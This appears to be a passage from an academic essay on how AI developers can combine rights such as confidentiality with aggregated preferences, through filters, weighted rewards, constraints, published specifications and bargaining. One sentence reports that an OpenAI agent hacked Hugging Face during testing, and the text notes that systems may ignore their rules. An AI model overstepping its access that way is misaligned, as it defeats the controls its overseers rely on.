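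Better-balanced data would remove such accidental weights in the linear case. Suppose that a linear reward respects unanimity for every possible pair of outputs, and that at least one change in the features would please everyone. The reward must then be a weighted sum of the annotators' utilities with no negative weights, much as in Harsanyi's theorem. Otherwise, some change in the features would lower the reward but leave no annotator worse off by their own weights. Adding a small enough amount of the change that pleases everyone would make every annotator prefer the result, but the reward would still fall, which violates unanimity. A feature that no annotator cares about therefore gets a weight of zero. So a developer who achieves Hollender and Kraiczy's ideal conditions also rules out any weight for confidentiality beyond what annotators give it.

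A developer who wants to know whether a model gives a right some weight of its own should look at ties instead of unanimous preferences. The developer could collect pairs of answers that annotators rate equally good, where only one answer keeps a confidence, and check which gets the higher reward. Repeating the test after training on a different set of outputs would help distinguish a deliberate weight from an accidental one.

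### Choosing the loss or the policy

Several recent proposals start from the conditions a developer wants and derive a training method from them. In *Differential Voting*, An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026) design new losses to imitate particular voting rules. One loss is close to 0 when the model agrees with an annotator's choice and close to 1 when it disagrees, however large the reward gap. Minimising it comes close to minimising the number of disagreements, which is the aim of the Kemeny voting rule. For the six outputs, minimising a sharp enough version of this loss would produce the majority's ranking, with c′ above c.

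An and colleagues list both this loss and the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss as satisfying the Pareto principle. That is correct only if the model can represent the ranking that the voting rule selects. Ge and colleagues proved that a linear version of Kemeny's rule can also reverse a unanimous preference. A second loss, meant to imitate the Copeland rule, has weaker support because, in the theorem behind it, an output's wins are counted from the fitted rewards rather than from majority contests among annotators.

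Even if the reward respects unanimity, the trained language model can still give an answer that everyone considers worse more often than the better one. Developers usually limit how far training can move the model from its starting point. In the ideal case that Halpern and colleagues describe, the final probability of an output is proportional to its original probability times exp(βr), where r is the output's reward and β controls the strength of training. Suppose everyone prefers one of two answers, and its reward is higher by 1. If the model originally gave that answer 10% of the time and β is 1, after training it will give that answer about 23% of the time and the other about 77%.

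Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, apply their conditions directly to the policy, meaning the probability that a system gives each answer. Their starting point is that if 51% of people prefer one answer and 49% another, a policy that maximises the fitted reward always gives the first. They want each answer's probability to be at least some fixed fraction of the share of people who like it best. They also want to limit how much a group can gain by misreporting its preferences, and they want the policy to favour an answer that everyone prefers, which is a Pareto condition.

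Picking a person at random and giving that person's favourite answer would meet all these conditions. But pooled comparisons do not show what share of people like each answer best, because different populations can produce the same win rates. Kim and colleagues therefore work out which shares are consistent with the comparisons and choose a policy that works reasonably well for all of those shares.

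This approach gives annotators a fair share of influence, which none of the new losses does. But it conflicts with weak Pareto once people can compare lotteries. Suppose half the users get a utility of 10 from answer p, 0 from q and 9 from a compromise, while the other half get 10 from q, 0 from p and 9 from the compromise. A fully proportional policy gives p and q half the time each, so everyone's expected utility is 5. A weaker version of the condition lets the policy give the compromise more often but still requires it to give p and q some of the time, and every user would rather get the compromise every time.

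## Ways to combine rights and fairness rules with aggregated preferences

A developer who wants to protect confidentiality for its own sake, not only as much as annotators value it, has to add a rule. The rule can remove options before the system adds up utilities, add a term to the sum, break ties afterwards, or choose among the efficient options.

### Four designs on one menu

Suppose the shared assistant can choose between three options from earlier sections.

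| Option | User 1's file | Utilities | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | private | (5, 5) | 10 |
| B+ | disclosed, with compensation to user 1 and a cent for each user | (5.01, 5.01) | 10.02 |
| D | disclosed, to user 2's advantage | (4, 7) | 11 |

A filter removes every option that discloses the file and picks the option with the highest total from the rest. Here only A remains, although both users prefer B+. The developer also has to decide what the system should do when every option breaks a rule.

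A weighted score adds an amount w to the total of any option that keeps the file private. D wins if w is below 1, and A wins if it is above 1. B+ never wins, because it also discloses the file and has a lower total than D. Protecting user 1 from D therefore requires a weight more than fifty times the limit of 0.02 that weak Pareto sets on this menu. With a weight of 0.5, the system picks D, and no other option is better for both users. But it still ranks A above B+, even though both users prefer B+. If D were not available, it would pick A, and each user would get a cent less than under B+.

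The tie-breaking ordering also picks D. Since no two totals are equal, confidentiality has no effect at all.

The fourth design picks the fairest efficient option. Both users prefer B+ to A, so A is not efficient and the choice is between B+ and D. Both disclose the file, so they tie under a criterion based only on privacy. If the developer breaks the tie by total utility, the system picks D, which leaves user 1 worse off than under A. If the criterion also includes how well off the file's owner is, the system picks B+. Chang's F\* picks B+ in either case, because only B+ is better than A for both users.

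| Design | Choice | Premise given up, besides Pareto indifference | Do both users prefer another option? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | A | weak Pareto | yes, B+ |
| Weighted score, w = 2 | A | weak Pareto | yes, B+ |
| Weighted score, w = 0.5 | D | weak Pareto | no |
| Tie-breaker | D | continuity | no |
| Fairest efficient option, counting the owner's utility | B+ | independence and continuity | no |

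All four designs violate Pareto indifference, because each would choose A over B if they were the only options, even though A and B have the same utilities. The fourth is discontinuous because any shared gain, however small, eliminates A.

The last column covers only a single choice. If the file belongs to user 2 tomorrow and the option that exploits it gives (7, 4), a system that picks D today and that option tomorrow gives each user 11 over the two days. Picking B+ both times gives each of them 10.02, and picking A gives 10. So a system can choose an efficient option every day and still leave everyone worse off over time than another system would. This is a version of Kaplow and Shavell's symmetric case, and it depends on the users taking turns. If the file always belongs to user 1, two days of disclosure give (8, 14).

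### Waivers and separate control

A developer can let people waive the filter's protection, so that the file stays private unless user 1 agrees to disclose it. User 1 would accept B+ and refuse D, so the system chooses between A and B+ and picks B+, which has the higher total. F\* selects the same option from the menu above, but the waivable filter requires only a record of whose file it is, not a fairness ranking.

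The two methods differ when the owner gains and the other user loses. If user 1 agreed to a disclosure that gave (6.5, 4), the waivable filter would allow it, and it would be chosen for its total of 10.5. Under F\*, user 2 could insist on A. Whether that is an advantage depends on whether user 2 has any claim over user 1's file.

People can also waive protection for a series of choices. If both users expect to take turns, they can agree in advance to disclose each other's files and get 11 each. But someone who agrees may regret it when a particular file comes up. As with Gibbard's waivable rights, the system should ask people for consent instead of inferring it from their preferences.

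User 1 can waive only user 1's own claims. If the file contains a colleague's medical history, and disclosing it lowers her utility from 5 to 3, the users jointly gain 0.02 by consenting to B+, while she loses 2.

Giving each user control of a separate system avoids some conflicts entirely. If each user's assistant has its own storage and user 2's assistant cannot access user 1's file, nobody has to rank A against D. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that where a system has little effect on outsiders, people with separate systems lose only the gains they could have made by cooperating. They warn that where a system substantially harms others, disagreement about how it operates can lead to destructive conflict or exploitation.

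Someone then has to decide which effects on others justify a limit. Korinek and Balwit describe an ideal in which a system takes into account everyone it affects, but they consider it unattainable in practice and settle for a partial ranking of social outcomes. A partial ranking may be enough to set limits, since people could agree that no assistant should leak a stranger's medical records even if they disagree on how to rank every use of their own files.

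### Welfarist reasons for fixed rules

A developer who accepts welfarism can still want a filter. Kaplow and Shavell accept that rules of fairness can be useful proxies for welfare when welfare is hard to measure. Suppose that 100 requests each seem to offer a total gain of 1 from disclosing a file. In 90 cases the gain is real, but the other ten files contain damaging material that the assistant overlooks, and disclosing each of them lowers total utility by 20. Disclosing every file changes the total by 90 − 200 = −110, so a ban is better on purely welfarist grounds. If the assistant could recognise eight of the ten dangerous files, disclosing the rest would bring a net gain of 90 − 40 = 50, and this argument for the ban would fail.

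OpenAI gives similar reasons for its Model Spec, a public document describing how it wants its models to behave. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that some explicit policies make up for models' limited intelligence, although this is becoming less necessary. Others make up for limited context, since an assistant rarely knows a user's full situation or what will happen to its answer. Limited context will probably remain a problem for longer, because a more intelligent model still lacks facts that nobody has given it.

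Kaplow and Shavell also accept rules as limits on officials who might abuse their discretion. An honest, well-informed official might do better without the rule, but a society cannot count on having such officials. An AI system may likewise have learned the wrong goal, or a user may deceive it about who benefits from a disclosure. It is also easier to check whether a system disclosed a file than whether it estimated everyone's welfare honestly. OpenAI similarly describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, which models should not pursue autonomously.

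However, a rule restrains only a system that follows it. Channel NewsAsia's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the latest revision of the Model Spec came after OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had hacked the AI company Hugging Face during testing. If a system might ignore its rules, its developer also needs to restrict what the system can access.

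The third reason is that norms may work better as habits. Kaplow and Shavell think that norms such as keeping promises serve welfare partly because people learn them early and follow them without calculating. Someone who calculated each time would too often find an excuse to break them. They conclude that parents should teach these norms, but that people who design legal rules should still judge the rules by their effects on welfare. By analogy, the developer is like the rule designer and the model is like the child. A model that learns to keep confidences except when a calculation favours disclosure may disclose them too often. This is plausible, but only experiments can settle it. A rigid habit could also cause harm, for example if an assistant refused to tell a paramedic about an unconscious user's allergy.

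These reasons can justify a fixed rule without conflicting with the Pareto principle, because a welfarist can apply the principle to whole policies. If both users have higher expected utility under a ban than under discretion, weak Pareto ranks the ban higher, even though it will sometimes lead to A when both would prefer B+. Disclosing only harmless files would be better still, but a system can do this only if it can recognise which files are harmless.

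This justification weakens when the effects are easy to measure. If both users understand B+ and ask for it, a welfarist would want an exception unless checking their consent costs more than the cents they gain. If two policies are equally good for everyone but one keeps more confidences, a welfarist must rank them equally. The same rule can rest on either view. For example, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that letting copyright holders veto the use of their work could be justified by respect for their claims as owners or by the judgment that everyone would prefer such a policy on reflection.

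### Published behaviour specifications

The Model Spec is one of the most detailed public examples of how a developer combines fixed rules with people's preferences. The version that OpenAI (2025) published in October 2025 ranks instructions by authority:

1. Root rules, which nobody can override.
2. System rules, which only OpenAI can set or change.
3. Instructions from developers who build applications on the model.
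4. Instructions from users.
5. Guidelines, which give way even to hints in the context.

Root rules are mostly prohibitions on behaviour that could contribute to catastrophic risks, cause direct physical harm, break the law or undermine the order of authority, so they work as a filter. If two root-level principles conflict, the model should default to inaction, which settles what to do when every other option breaks a rule. But inaction can also let people down. In the same document, OpenAI promises that users of its own products will have easy access to trustworthy safety-critical information, and a model that does not answer cannot provide it.

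These prohibitions conflict with the Pareto principle less often than the filter in the file example does, because most of them protect outsiders. A developer and a user may both want instructions for building a weapon, but its potential victims do not, so not everyone affected is worse off if the request is refused. A conflict is more likely when the only people a rule protects want it waived.

Below the system level, the order of authority settles disagreements by rank, without weighing people's preferences against each other. The developer prevails over the user, who decides whatever the developer has left open. This resembles the dictatorship in Arrow's theorem, with a second person who decides whatever the first does not care about. It gives consistent answers and follows any instruction that both support, but it gives the developer more influence than the user.

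When two messages of equal authority conflict, the later one overrides the earlier one. This makes sense when a single user changes their mind. If two users shared a conversation, applying the rule literally would let whoever wrote last decide.

The Model Spec's defaults work much like waivable protections. Users can override a default such as objectivity only with an explicit instruction, whereas context alone can override a guideline about tone. OpenAI therefore requires something close to actual consent for the more important defaults and infers consent from context for the rest. However, developers can also override user-level defaults, so a developer may waive a protection meant for the user.

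OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the new version as a reorganisation around underlying values, including faithfulness to human intent, which comes first, and harm minimisation. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), harm minimisation means respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. The boundaries thus rule out some options, and the model judges the rest by their consequences. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the text with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

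Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle. If user-level principles still work as they did in the 2025 version, a user can explicitly override this one. But side effects often fall on other people, whose protection a user has no authority to waive. The more of those effects the firmer rules already cover, the less this matters.

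OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. Mowshowitz adds that many of the new examples have obvious answers, so they do not teach a model what to do in difficult cases. This is a serious weakness for rules about rights, because these rules matter most when preferences conflict with them.

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) criticises written specifications more generally, arguing that plain text does not distinguish lasting values from slogans and lacks the structure needed for reliable moral reasoning. One bad outcome it lists is an automated moderator that bans members of minorities for reclaiming slurs, so that a rule meant to protect a group silences it. To address such problems, OpenAI supplements the rules with examples and lists of considerations, much as courts supplement a constitution with case law. This helps with cases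 that someone has thought of, but the model still has to work out which precedent fits a new case.

### Rules as terms in training

A prohibition written as an absolute rule can become a weighted term, rather than a filter, when it is used in training. Conitzer and colleagues describe constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic that uses a list of written principles. A language model first revises its answers to fit principles drawn from the list. Another model then compares pairs of answers against the principles, and developers use the probabilities it assigns to the answers to train a reward model. The reward model gives each answer a single score, so an answer that breaks a principle can still get the higher score if it does well enough in other ways.

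Developers can also train a separate reward model for each value and combine the scores. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues note that the weights can vary with the context, for example when a user selects a different mode. This approach makes the trade-off between helpfulness and privacy visible and easy to adjust, but because the result is still a weighted score, it protects user 1 from D only if the weight on privacy is large enough.

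The developer can instead constrain training, maximising expected total utility on the condition that the assistant discloses files in at most 1% of requests. If each request offers a choice between A and D, the best policy picks D 1% of the time and A otherwise, for an expected total of 10.01. A common way to find such a policy is to subtract a penalty for each disclosure and adjust its size until the condition holds. Here the penalty settles at 1, which gives A and D equal scores. If D's total were 110 instead of 11, the penalty would rise to 100 and disclosures would stay at 1%.

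A constraint of this kind therefore limits disclosure no matter how much others would gain from it, whereas a fixed weight does not. But training will use up the permitted 1% of violations on the requests where disclosure brings the largest gain. The people whose files are most useful to others then have the least protection, although a right is meant to protect people in exactly these cases. The constraint can also violate weak Pareto, because the assistant would have to refuse most disclosures even if both users wanted them all.

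A developer who wants a true filter can add a separate check that blocks prohibited outputs after the model produces them. OpenAI notes that its products include monitoring and policy enforcement as well as the model. Such a check can block only the violations it recognises. In an example from Korinek and Balwit, a developer leaves race out of the data for a hiring system, but the system infers it from names and addresses and discriminates anyway.

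### Rules drafted with public input

If a company writes the rules alone, its view of rights replaces that of the people its system affects. Conitzer and colleagues point out that the researchers who developed constitutional AI chose the initial principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that safe and ethical systems need a more principled method. They suggest drawing on research into citizens' assemblies, elected representatives and schemes that let people delegate their votes. Some stakeholders, such as small children, would need others to speak for them.

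OpenAI has tried this on a modest scale. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025), it reports pilot studies with about 1,000 people and cautions that these studies did not yet reflect broad perspectives. The company has since continued to collect public feedback under the name "collective alignment". This feedback can influence the rules, but OpenAI's own staff approve the final text.

One advantage of asking people about rules instead of individual answers is that someone who does not know whether they will be user 1 or user 2 has reason to consider both positions. But this does not guarantee a right to confidentiality. If a person is equally likely to be either user, their expected utility is 5.5 under D and 5 under A, so participants who care only about their own expected utility would vote to allow the disclosure. A ban would need support from people who dislike the risk of ending up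 with a utility of 4 or who value confidentiality in itself. Drafting rules by vote is also a form of aggregation, so a majority can leave out a protection that only a minority needs.

### Bargaining and social contracts

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues want to replace preference aggregation with standards negotiated for each kind of AI system. They argue that nobody could work out which outcome best satisfies everyone's preferences, that AI developers have no incentive to build a system that serves humanity impartially, and that such a system would concentrate immense power. People may also find it easier to agree that assistants should keep confidences than to agree on how to compare everyone's welfare.

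On one account, such an agreement is fair only if everyone gains relative to a fair starting position. Suppose user 2 can compensate user 1 for the disclosure in D, unit for unit. If user 1 has the right to refuse, they bargain from A. D's total is 1 higher than A's, and splitting this gain equally gives (5.5, 5.5). If user 2 is free to disclose the file, they bargain from D and the result is still (4, 7). The assistant discloses the file in both cases, so the right to confidentiality affects how the users share the gains but not whether the file stays private. That is acceptable if confidentiality is something user 1 may sell. But bargaining cannot establish who has the right, because the starting position depends on who has it.

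Another account, drawing on Rawls and the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, requires standards that nobody could reasonably reject. One way to make this precise is to define a person's complaint against an option as the gap between their utility under it and the highest utility they could have had, and then choose the option whose largest individual complaint is smallest.

| Option | User 1's complaint | User 2's complaint | Strongest complaint |
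|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.01 | 2 | 2 |
| B+ | 0 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| D | 1.01 | 0 | 1.01 |

This test selects D, the option that exploits user 1's file. To avoid that result, a contractualist has to say that user 2's complaint is unreasonable because user 2 has no claim to benefit from someone else's file. Many people would accept this, but then the contractualist is assuming the right to confidentiality rather than deriving it from the agreement.

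The objection Zhi-Xuan and colleagues discuss most is that people may fail to agree. They reply that a system could follow standards people would accept in a hypothetical negotiation, that separate systems are often good enough, and that people can still negotiate minimum safety standards where the stakes are high. The first reply is the weakest, because predicting what people would accept requires much of the same information about their interests that makes aggregation difficult. The claim that rules are easier to agree on than rankings of outcomes is more convincing. OpenAI reports that its staff often reached consensus once they wrote down a trade-off precisely, although employees of one company probably disagree less than the public does.

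Bargaining for mutual advantage also offers little to people who have nothing to trade. In the earlier example, where 100 users gain if an outsider's file is disclosed, the users have no reason to negotiate with the outsider unless the outsider can already refuse. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues favour a more demanding view, that developers must be able to justify a system's standards to each person affected. This view is still difficult to put into practice. Edelman and colleagues include contractualist models among approaches they describe as still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.
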